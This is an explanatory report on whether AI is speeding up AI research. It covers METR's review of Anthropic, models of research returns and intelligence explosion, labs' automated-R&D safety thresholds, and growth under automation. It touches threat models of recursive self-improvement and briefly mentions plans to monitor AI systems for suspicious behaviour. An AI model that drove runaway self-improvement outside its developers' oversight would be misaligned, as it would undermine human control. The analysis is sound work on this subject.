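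Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that AI help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would now be progressing at about 1.2 times the old pace without the extra help from AI.

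According to AP's (2026) report of the finding, Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's claim is narrower because it concerns well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and checkable answers. Epoch AI's test is a good reason to keep that qualification. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index but were 17 points apart on Epoch's real work. Two models can therefore have similar scores on such an index and differ a lot in usefulness, and a rise in the index may overstate or understate the change in practical ability.

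Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, by contrast, saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress in October, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and its increased investment.

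### Can all these findings be true?

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from measuring different things. Anthropic's 80% refers to who wrote the code, while Google's 88% refers to whether a person was involved in the change. If an Anthropic engineer told Claude what to build and then reviewed the code, that work would count towards both figures.

Large gains in coding can also shrink to small gains in progress. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering work 1.6 times faster but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster, and gives three reasons for the difference:

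- Engineering is only part of the human work.
- Human work is only one ingredient of better algorithms; experiments also need computing.
- Better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress. The rest comes from larger training runs and more spending on data.

Suppose better algorithms account for 70% of progress and AI makes them arrive 1.25 times as fast, while the rest continues as before. Overall progress is then 0.7 × 1.25 + 0.3, or about 1.18 times as fast. To double overall progress, AI would have to make better algorithms arrive more than 2.4 times as fast. An eightfold rise in code can therefore occur with little or no visible acceleration, which could be the case at Google DeepMind. That rise wouldn't by itself produce the doubling METR estimates at Anthropic, so if METR is right, AI must be helping with much more than typing code.

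Epoch's result is easier to reconcile with fast progress because an agent can save a lot of time without meeting the standard for staff. For example, an agent might take one hour to draft an analysis that would take a person 16 hours, and the person might then spend four hours correcting it. The draft would fail Epoch's test, but the person would spend three quarters less time on the analysis. Such savings are possible only when checking is much quicker than doing the job, as it often is for code with good tests but often isn't for open-ended research. Epoch's tasks also come from its own work as a research group that studies AI, so they are an imperfect guide to work inside a company that trains models.

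The two accounts that are hardest to reconcile both come from Google DeepMind. Less than two months after the company reported steady progress, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains that this meant AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors, not AI working alone. That meaning is consistent with the company's report that people still take part in 88% of code changes.

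Things may also have changed between October and late November, when the company was releasing Gemini 4 models in quick succession. But more frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster progress, since each model may improve less on the one before. AI can be a major factor even when the pace is steady, because if improvements become harder to find, a company may need more and more help from AI just to maintain its old rate. A steady index shows that progress did not accelerate, but not how fast it would have been without AI. An executive's interview without numbers is weaker evidence than Google DeepMind's October report, which included measurements.

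METR's figure of 2 partly conflicts with the lower estimates for AI companies in general. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The best reading of the evidence is that Anthropic's progress on checkable tasks has accelerated, probably mainly because of AI. The size of the effect is much less certain, and there is little reason to assume that every laboratory has seen the same acceleration.

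### What outsiders cannot see

METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing all of it might not end the argument.

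The hidden material matters most for the claims that go furthest beyond the index. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic removed the analysis of the individual bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't check, for example, whether METR gave enough weight to a shortage of chips. They also can't reproduce the estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. METR itself did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

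Unreleased models also make the rate of progress harder to judge. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models could conclude that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. That conclusion does not fit the data once scores from Anthropic's internal models are included. Anyone who relies on public releases may notice an acceleration months late, or mistake a company's release schedule for its rate of progress.

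Companies can also describe the same evidence differently in public and in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which it called more likely too high than too low, but added that the company might plausibly have passed 2 overall. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's own early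 warning threshold.

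## At what point would AI toolmaking speed itself up?

AI toolmaking would keep speeding itself up if each improvement in AI sped up research more than the growing difficulty of finding new improvements slowed it. Evidence from past research suggests that AI software could meet this condition once AI does all the research, but the estimates are too uncertain to show whether it would. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace doesn't show that the condition has been met, because progress can speed up once and then stay at its new pace.

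### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that people would build such a machine in the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*.

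The missed date doesn't refute Good's argument, but "unquestionably" is too strong. Suppose a machine with an ability of 100 designs one with 110, which designs one with 115, and each later gain is also half the size of the last. Every machine is better than its designer, but none reaches 120. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later restated Good's claim as a question about the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", or how much ability a machine gains by using its ability to improve itself.

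Good also started with a finished machine that outdoes everyone. The blog Planned Obsolescence described a more gradual version when GPT-4 was new. Researchers hand a little of their work to current models, which makes the next models easier to build, and those models can take on more of the work. The process could therefore speed up long before any machine meets Good's definition. People who discuss a "threshold" for AI toolmaking may have any of four things in mind:

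| Meaning of "threshold" | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A level of ability | An AI system designs AI better than any person | Whether each better system arrives sooner than the last |
| A share of work automated | AI does 90% of research tasks | How much the other 10% holds up the rest |
| An observed speed-up | Two years' progress in one year | What caused it, and whether the pace will keep rising |
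| A self-sustaining feedback | Each improvement speeds up the next, even with no new chips | When it starts and how long it lasts |

### The condition for acceleration

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, explain the feedback with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers contain enough improvements to run two such researchers on the same chips, so the first doubling takes two months. If every further doubling needs three times as many papers as the one before, the next two take 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If every doubling needs only 1.5 times as many, the next two take 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and the number of researchers would become infinite after eight months if physical limits didn't stop it first. Progress speeds up only if each doubling needs less than twice as many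 papers as the one before.

A standard economic model of research makes this more precise. Let *A* be the quality of AI methods, measured by how much useful work a given set of chips can do, and let *R* be research effort. *A* then grows at the rate

g = θ · R^λ · A^(−β)

Here θ is a constant that sets the scale. λ measures the returns to effort and is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as methods improve.

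When AI does all the research, effort depends on how many AI researchers the available chips can run. That number is proportional to computing power, *C*, multiplied by *A*. Replacing *R* with *C* · *A* gives

g = θ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

With *C* fixed, growth accelerates as *A* rises if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if the research returns, *r* = λ/β, are above 1. In the long run, *r* is also the number of times *A* doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, so researchers can estimate it from past data.

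For example, suppose λ is 0.6. Doubling *A* doubles research effort, which by itself would raise the growth rate by 52%. But ideas also become harder to find. If β is 0.5, this cuts the rate by 29%, and growth ends up about 7% faster (1.516 × 0.707 ≈ 1.07). If β is 0.75, it cuts the rate by 41%, and growth ends up about 10% slower.

Small changes like these take a long time to add up. The next table assumes that λ is 0.6 and that the first doubling of *A* takes six months.

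| β | *r* | Time for ten doublings | Length of the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 1.9 years | 15 days |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 3.7 years | 3.2 months |
| 0.6 | 1 | 5 years | 6 months |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 8.3 years | 15 months |

The pace of progress does not change sharply at *r* = 1. When *r* is 1.2, ten doublings make the methods about 1,000 times better but progress only about twice as fast. In practice, the difference between an *r* of 1.2 and an *r* of 3 matters more than whether *r* is just above or just below 1.

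An *r* below 1 also doesn't rule out a burst of very fast progress. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which AI takes over research, the first doubling takes three days, and *r* is 0.9. Progress slows after that, but the first year still brings about 30 doublings, compared with around six a year when they wrote. A later model by Davidson and Houlden therefore includes *r*, the initial jump in speed, and the distance to physical limits.

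### How large are the returns?

Epoch AI has estimated *r* for several kinds of software by comparing growth in efficiency with growth in research effort. Eth and Davidson collect these estimates and add two others:

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (90% range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Learning by trial and error, measured by the data needed | 1.6 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 |
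| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Programs that check whether logical conditions can all be true | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4, very rough |
| Graphics chips, 2006 to 2022 | About 5 |

Eth and Davidson's best guess is that *r* for AI software is between 1 and 4. This range depends partly on upward adjustments they made because measures of efficiency leave out new abilities and improvements made after a model's main training. Each adjustment might double *r*. Without them, the image-recognition estimate, which they consider the most relevant, is above 1, but its range extends well below 1.

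The image-recognition estimate has other weaknesses. It measures research effort crudely, by counting the people who published papers in the field. It also measures how efficiently people could train systems, while the feedback depends more directly on how cheaply a company can run them. And *r* must eventually fall as software approaches the limit of what a given set of chips can do, though nobody knows how far away that limit is.

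The best-known evidence that ideas are getting harder to find comes from Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), they found that doubling computer chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

These findings are compatible with acceleration, because the condition allows ideas to get harder to find as long as β stays below λ. Between 1971 and 2011, for example, investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold while the computing power of a chip rose a million-fold, according to *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Computing power therefore doubled about 20 times while investment doubled about 4.2 times, so *r* is about 4.8. But Davidson, Halperin and colleagues note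 in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that returns have diminished much faster in other sectors.

### When AI does only part of the research

The condition above applies when AI does all the research. Suppose instead that AI accounts for a share *s* of research effort, a fixed number of people supply the rest, and more AI work can make up for a shortage of human work. Effort then rises with *A* to the power *s*, and growth accelerates only if *s* × *r* is above 1. AI must therefore account for more than half of the effort if *r* is 2, and more than 83% if *r* is 1.2.

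This helps to explain why earlier tools for making tools didn't lead to runaway improvement. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) discusses Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build better computer tools, then use those to build even better ones. In 1968 his team showed the public the mouse, video conferencing and linked text. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools never seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving tools.

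Robin Hanson, an economist, concludes that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, so a small group or a single AI system is unlikely to race ahead. Yudkowsky replies that what matters is how quickly a project's output becomes an input to its own work, and that Engelbart's project was weak in this respect. The equation supports Yudkowsky. If tools twice as good made Engelbart's team only 7% more productive, *s* was about 0.1, and *r* would have had to exceed 10. An AI system that does the research itself makes *s* much larger. But Hanson's point still applies if most of the small insights come from people using the tools outside the laboratory.

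The calculation assumed, generously, that AI work can replace human work. Often it can't, because one step has to wait for another. If a research project takes 100 days and AI does 90 days' worth of the work ten times faster, that part takes 9 days and the other 10 days are unchanged. The project then takes 19 days, which is 5.3 times faster. If AI makes the 90 days' work instant, the project still takes 10 days, so it is only 10 times faster. To make it 100 times faster, AI would have to remove 99 of the 100 days.

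The answer depends heavily on which of these assumptions is used. Davidson and colleagues calculate that economic growth could become explosive once AI does 13% of the tasks in every sector, including research, but in their model, slow human tasks don't hold up the rest. If they do, making 13% of the work instant makes the whole only 1.15 times as fast. Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks are important but argue that automating new tasks quickly enough could offset them.

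A bottleneck can also shrink. Eth and Davidson point out that if AI took over 95% of research tasks, people could all move to the remaining 5%, which would then receive 20 times as much human effort. The extra effort would help with a backlog of code to review, but it wouldn't shorten a three-month training run.

### Do better algorithms need more chips?

The most disputed bottleneck is computing power for experiments. Past improvements in AI software came while researchers had more and more chips to test their ideas on. If the extra chips caused much of the improvement, the estimates of *r* are too high.

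Counting computing as a research input could greatly lower estimates of *r*, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose algorithms improve by 60% a year while the number of researchers grows by 40%, which suggests that *r* is 1.5. Now suppose that computing for experiments makes up half of the research effort and grows by 100% a year. Total effort then grows by about 70%, and *r* is only 0.86. If useful experiments also need as much computing as before, better AI can increase only the labour half of the effort, and the effective value of *r* falls to 0.43.

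Eth and Davidson think AI researchers could find ways around the limit. Better software reduces the computing power needed for an experiment of a given size, so the same chips can run more experiments. AI researchers could remove bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and work more on methods that need little computing, such as scaffolds. They could also learn from small models, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power used for GPT-4.

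The GPT-4 example is good evidence that small experiments can show how a known method will perform at a larger scale. It is weaker evidence that they can show which new methods will work, since some abilities appear only in large models. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that experiments may have to grow along with the best models, in which case a fixed supply of chips would allow fewer experiments. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how small an experiment can be while still being informative about the best models.

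Training time imposes a similar limit. If each generation of models needs a three-month training run, a company can produce at most four successive generations a year, however fast its AI researchers work. More efficient training could shorten the runs, but the company would give up the larger models it could have trained in three months.

AI could also help to supply more chips. Forethought, an Oxford research institute, estimates a chance of about 50% that better software alone would keep progress accelerating, 65% for better chip technology alone and 80% for producing more chips alone. These figures are subjective judgements. The chip feedbacks look more reliable, partly because chip research has had such high returns, but they are slower because they require new factories. According to 80,000 Hours, forecasters who emphasise software expect an explosion lasting 3 to 12 months, while those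 who emphasise chips and robots expect a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years.

### Would faster AI research make AI better at everything?

Even a self-sustaining feedback loop might improve only some abilities. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that AI systems become good at what they can practise, and that AI companies have no way to let them practise most things. The internet holds a great deal of working code, but for jobs such as negotiating a deal it has only descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on these to learning chess from commentary instead of games.

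Reed doubts that simulation can fill the gap, because AI researchers shut in a data centre couldn't tell whether a simulated customer or voter behaved like a real one. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. As an example, he cites a finding that software maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass automatic grading.

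This objection doesn't contradict the equation, but it narrows what *A* means. Eth and Davidson define a doubling of software by its effect on AI research, so *r* could be above 1 even if AI got no better at running a company. Reed's argument is weaker where a skill learned on checkable problems transfers to other problems, and he admits that his claim about missing data is partly a guess. AI companies can also learn from how customers use their models. But this takes time, so if Reed is right, knowing the speed of AI research would not help much in predicting when AI will be able to do other work.

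### The companies' thresholds

AI companies have written thresholds for AI research automation into their safety policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version effective July 2026, has a threshold that can be met through either ability or speed. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) also cover both, and OpenAI's has a "High" level and a more serious "Critical" one. Companies revise these documents often. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, so the 2025 wording from the other two may no longer be current.

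| Policy | Level of ability | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | Anthropic observes or expects double the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of automation |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI could do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a comparable cost | The use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past |
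| OpenAI "High", April 2025 | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | None |
| OpenAI "Critical", April 2025 | An AI agent outperforms human research scientists | A generation of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

Anthropic's threshold is a twofold speed-up, while OpenAI's is fivefold. Only Anthropic explicitly counts a speed-up that it expects but has not yet observed.

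Anthropic defines a doubling as fitting two years of progress at the earlier pace into one. If computing and algorithms together used to make AI 9 times better in a year, a doubled pace would make it 81 times better. The new pace must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling its researchers' productivity. If λ is 0.6, for example, research effort would have to rise about 3.2 times to double the pace at which methods improve.

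Anthropic's policy also requires that continuing the trend seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. This is close to requiring self-sustaining feedback, but *r* doesn't have to be above 1, because that threshold assumes a fixed number of chips and Anthropic can keep buying more.

### Anthropic's declaration

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that this seems to conflict with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier. In the card, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the card concerns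 a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

The declaration is therefore moderate evidence that a further acceleration is likely, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic's models can replace its researchers, which the company says Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to doing. Anthropic has seen far more of the relevant data than anyone else, and a company selling shares has a legal reason to disclose risks, though it might also benefit if investors believe progress is fast. Outsiders can't check the reasoning. METR says Anthropic redacted forecasts for future models, and Zinner notes that the filing doesn't specify which models the company means, how much acceleration it expects, or when.

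If the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to keep comprehensive records of its critical AI development work, use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, and start ambitious security research. Its policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own.

### Can a gradual process have a useful threshold?

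If AI takes over research gradually, nothing special happens when research reaches exactly double its old pace, but a cut-off can still be useful. Doctors, for instance, need a level at which to start treating high blood pressure, even though blood pressure rises continuously. They have to be able to measure that level, and it has to come early enough for treatment to help.

A threshold that requires full automation of AI research comes late. METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially before it was fully automated. A threshold based on one system's ability could miss the acceleration altogether. AI Prospects' *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* describes AI research as a network of specialised tools, each of which removes some routine work and makes new work possible. Such a network could speed up research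 greatly even if no single tool could replace a researcher.

An observed speed-up is easier to tie to evidence, but that evidence also arrives late. If a company needs a year of results to confirm that its pace has doubled, its models will by then have made two years' progress at the old rate. In an October filing, Anthropic warned investors that it might recognise a significant acceleration only afterwards, and in a November filing it added that this had already happened. METR and Anthropic also had trouble dating the change. METR thought the July models might already have crossed the threshold, but most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

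Measurement may become harder as it becomes more important. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Anthropic counts expected progress, which gives people more time to act but replaces a measurement that outsiders could in principle repeat with a forecast they have to take on trust.

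Several earlier, simpler thresholds would probably work better than one late one, and Anthropic's policy mentions this possibility. A company could tighten its security when AI runs most experiments without supervision, and again when progress is 1.5 times as fast as before. Neither threshold would mark the start of a self-sustaining feedback loop. To detect that, a company would have to check whether its pace of progress kept rising after allowing for new chips and staff. Outsiders could confirm the result only if the company also published its figures for chips and staff.

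Anthropic once hoped that crossing a threshold would also help persuade other companies and governments to act, but they would have to agree that someone had crossed it. A company can reasonably take precautions because it expects a doubling, but if it keeps its forecasts secret, others have little basis for doing the same.

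## How much faster could an economy grow if machines made its machines?

An economy in which machines did all the work, including making more machines, could grow several times as fast as rich countries do now. How soon that might happen depends mainly on how long some tasks still need people, and economists disagree widely about this. One well-known estimate is that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, while in one simplified model output becomes infinite within six years.

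### Growth from better machines

Better machines were a major source of growth long before AI. *Long-Run Implications of Investment-Specific Technological Change* (Greenwood, Hercowitz and Krusell, 1997) estimates how much of US growth after the Second World War came from new, more efficient capital goods, rather than from improvements that raise output whatever equipment people use, such as better management.

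Their method relies on prices. If a machine of a given quality becomes cheaper relative to consumer goods, the economy must have become better at making machines, because giving up the same amount of consumption now yields more of them. But official price indexes missed many improvements in quality. A computer that costs the same as last year's but does twice as much has effectively halved in price. Greenwood and colleagues therefore used equipment prices that the economist Robert Gordon had adjusted for quality. In their model of the economy, the rate of improvement these prices implied accounted for "the major part of growth".

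*Investment-Specific Technical Change in the US (1947–2000)* (Cummins and Violante, 2002) extended Gordon's adjustments to 24 types of equipment and software and found that quality improved by about 4% a year. At that rate, the same spending buys twice as much effective equipment after 18 years. Buildings have improved too, though less visibly. *How Much of Economic Growth Is Fueled by Investment-Specific Technological Progress?* (Gort, Greenwood and Rupert, 1999) gives the example of Chicago's skyscrapers, which rose from 10 storeys in 1885 to 110 in 1974. It attributes more than half of US growth to technological advances in equipment and structures together.

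These figures show where the improvement appeared, but people designed the better machines and usually ran them. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue that automating more kinds of work mattered even more than improving existing machines. They calculate that 87% of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, even if their existing kinds of machine had kept improving. This is because the work that people still did by hand would have held everything else back.

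The 87% depends on a history of automation that came from ChatGPT. Jones and Tonetti asked it to list the important tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one over time. They call this measurement "heroic". In their main estimate, machines improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at the tasks each performed. If automation spread half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that advantage could be as small as 0.1 points.

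### Machines that make machines

A country can't normally keep growing just by adding machines. If the number of workers is fixed, each extra machine has fewer people to run it and adds less output than the one before. In a common textbook formula, output rises with the cube root of the number of machines, so doubling the machines raises output by only 26% but doubles the wear and tear. Eventually all the country's investment goes to replacing worn-out machines, and growth stops unless technology improves.

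If machines can do all the work, no shortage of workers holds them back. Output is then

Y = A · K

where *K* is the stock of machines and *A* is how much each unit of machinery produces in a year. If people invest a share *s* of output and a share *δ* of the machines wears out each year, the stock grows at the rate

g = sA − δ

With *s* = 0.3, *A* = 0.4 and *δ* = 0.05, growth is 7% a year. Machines worth $100 produce $40 of output, and $12 of that is spent on new machines. Machines worth $5 wear out, so the stock grows to $107, and it grows 7% again the next year. Even with no new inventions, output doubles about every ten years.

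An *A* of 0.4 is more optimistic than it looks. Jones and Tonetti's model of the US economy starts with a stock of capital worth 2.5 times annual output, which also works out at 0.4 of output per unit of capital, but today people do much of the work. The calculation therefore assumes that machines could replace everyone without the economy needing any more machinery for each unit of output. Investing 30% of output is also more than the 20% in their model. Growth is very sensitive to both numbers:

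| Output per unit of machinery (*A*) | Growth if people invest 20% of output | Growth if people invest 30% of output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1% | 1% |
| 0.4 | 3% | 7% |
| 0.8 | 11% | 19% |

Self-reproducing machines therefore bring fast growth only if they are also cheap compared with what they produce. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) gives a reason to expect that they will be. Once labour no longer limits output, the most profitable research is research that makes machines more productive, so *A* should rise. If *A* rose by 10% a year in the example above, growth would increase from 7% to 14% after five years and 26% after ten.

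Growth also depends on what the machines can make. Suppose they can build other machines without help, but producing the things people consume still takes human work. Trammell and Korinek describe one version of this case in which consumption grows at only a fraction of the rate at which machines multiply. If that fraction is a third, a stock of machines growing at 7% a year raises consumption by about 2.3% a year, close to what rich countries are used to. If machines are even poorer substitutes for people in making consumer goods, consumption can grow only as fast as technology makes those people more productive.

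Natural resources are another possible limit. Trammell and Korinek think they are unlikely to stop growth in the foreseeable future, since payments for them make up less than 5% of the economy and sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it. Resources would still slow growth somewhat. If payments for land made up 5% of the economy and the population stayed fixed, technology that improved by 1% a year would support growth of about 20% a year in a fully automated economy, compared with about 1.5% in one where labour was still essential. Growth could stay at 20% only if machines could keep making up for a shortage of land. Otherwise, land would eventually limit growth.

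Trammell and Korinek also argue that full automation doesn't require a sudden breakthrough in AI. If someone can build a machine that does everything a worker does, rising wages will eventually make it worth buying, whatever it costs. But this could take a very long time. If wages double every 35 years and the machine costs eight times as much as a worker, it will become competitive after about a century. Cheaper and more capable AI would bring that date forward.

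### Automating production or automating research

The threshold for self-accelerating AI research concerns only one part of the economy. Trammell and Korinek compare how growth would change if AI automated production, research or both.

Automating production has the more predictable effect, because machines that can replace workers can also build more machines. Automating research alone could have a much larger or much smaller effect. Research returns seem to be far lower across the whole economy than in AI software. The economy-wide figure is about one-third by one estimate, below the threshold of 1 that fully automated research would need to sustain growth with a constant population. If the population grew by 1% a year, automating research would raise long-run growth in output per person only from about 0.33% to 0.5% a year.

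The estimate of one-third may be too low. According to a study that Trammell and Korinek cite, research has drawn in less able people as it has expanded. Allowing for this raises the estimate to about three-fifths. AI avoids the problem because a company can run many copies of its best model. Long-run growth would then rise from 0.6% to 1.5% a year, which is still far from explosive.

But the economy could go through a burst of much faster progress before it settled at its long-run rate. Trammell and Korinek calculate that Nvidia's chips in use in early 2026 could support about 10 million virtual researchers, about as many researchers as the world has now, if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain. That capacity has been doubling every ten months. The assumption about efficiency is a large one, but if it held, the burst might last long enough for the virtual researchers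 to work out how to automate production as well, which would make the faster growth permanent.

Even so, several things could hold automated research back. It may need information that comes only from making and selling things, and millions of AI researchers would then have to wait for the rest of the economy to produce it. Companies may also lose their reason to pay for research. A firm profits from a better process only until a rival finds a better one, and if that takes weeks instead of years, the firm may never recover its costs. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* notes that standard growth models implausibly put no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, though it still concludes that a technological explosion is likely.

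If AI automates both production and research, each reinforces the other. Better technology raises output, the economy can use the extra output to build more machines, and some of those machines do more research. Growth can then keep accelerating even if returns to research are much lower than they would need to be if AI automated research alone.

### How partial automation could add up

Explosive growth may not require full automation. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which AI does only some of the tasks in each sector. The model includes two kinds of feedback: progress in one field of research helps others, as when better chips speed up work on software, and higher output pays for more research and more chips.

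These effects can build on each other. Suppose every 1% gain in output allows more investment and research, which eventually add another 0.5%. That 0.5% then leads to another 0.25%, and so on, until the initial 1% gain has grown to a total of 2%. If each gain instead leads to another 0.9 times as large, the total is 10%. If each leads to another of the same size, the total grows without limit.

This is why the last few tasks automated before the threshold matter much more than the first few. Davidson and colleagues calculate that AI would have to do 8% of the tasks in every sector to double the long-run growth rate, and 13% to cause explosive growth. Automating a task in chip research moves the economy about ten times as far toward explosive growth as automating a task in producing ordinary goods, because returns to chip research have diminished so slowly.

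In their most dramatic result, a simple simulation in which AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks elsewhere, output becomes infinite within six years. No real economy can do that, so the date is better read as the point where the equations stop being useful. The simulation also leaves out bottlenecks, and the main dispute is over how quickly companies could automate their way past them. Even without bottlenecks, an economy only just past the threshold could take many decades to reach extreme growth.

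### What would it cost to keep AI a tool?

If autonomous agents would make an economy grow much faster, keeping AI a tool would mean giving up some of that growth. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025) tries to estimate how much by comparing two imaginary economies. In "Tool World", AI only helps people. In "Agent World", AI agents can replace any worker or researcher, and after a certain date they can also help produce more agents. Sytsma simulated both economies from 2025 to 2045 a thousand times, with different values for the model's uncertain inputs.

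| | Average growth a year | Growth a year in the median run | Average output in 2045 (economy without AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points faster than Tool World on average, and the report variously describes its economy in 2045 as three times, 3.6 times or nearly four times as large. These numbers seem inconsistent. Over 20 years, an economy growing at 5.8% a year reaches 3.09 times its original size, and one growing at 2% reaches 1.49 times. If both start at the same size, the first ends up only 2.1 times as large as the second.

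Sytsma doesn't explain the difference, but it almost certainly comes from averaging the results of the runs. Because growth compounds, the fastest runs raise the average final level of output much more than they raise the average growth rate. Suppose that Agent World grows no faster than Tool World in half the runs and 7.6 points faster in the other half. The average gap is still 3.8 points, but Agent World ends up either the same size as Tool World or 4.2 times as large, for an average ratio of 2.6. In some of Sytsma's runs, Agent World became several orders of magnitude larger. If one run in a thousand ended with an economy 1,000 times as large, it would add 1 to the average ratio.

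The figure of 3.6 is therefore a correct average, but it doesn't represent the model's typical result. With the median growth rates, Agent World would end up only about 1.65 times as large as Tool World, which is still a huge gain for 20 years.

The model's design also widens the gap. Tools in Tool World make researchers 10% to 90% more productive but don't directly help anyone else. An accountant with an AI tool produces no more than one without it, except through the general progress of technology. Agents in Agent World can do every job, and each does the work of one to ten people. Sytsma presents the two worlds as extremes and assumes that developers have made the agents safe, so the result is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. It depends most on how many agents a given amount of computing can support, which Sytsma varies by a factor of 1,000 and classes as having no direct evidence.

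Sytsma also estimates that the advantages of Tool World, such as greater safety, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's GDP to make up for the lost output, depending on how much one dislikes risk. Sytsma considers this fairly low, since Agent World might involve a risk of human extinction. However, the calculation stops in 2045, and the lost output would keep rising if Agent World kept growing faster.

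### The case for modest growth

Jones and Tonetti make the most detailed case for slow change. They compare the economy's tasks to links in a chain, where output depends most on the weakest link. For example, a hospital with infinitely good software still needs someone to help a confused patient through the night. Their argument resembles the one about bottlenecks in AI research, but it covers everything an economy produces.

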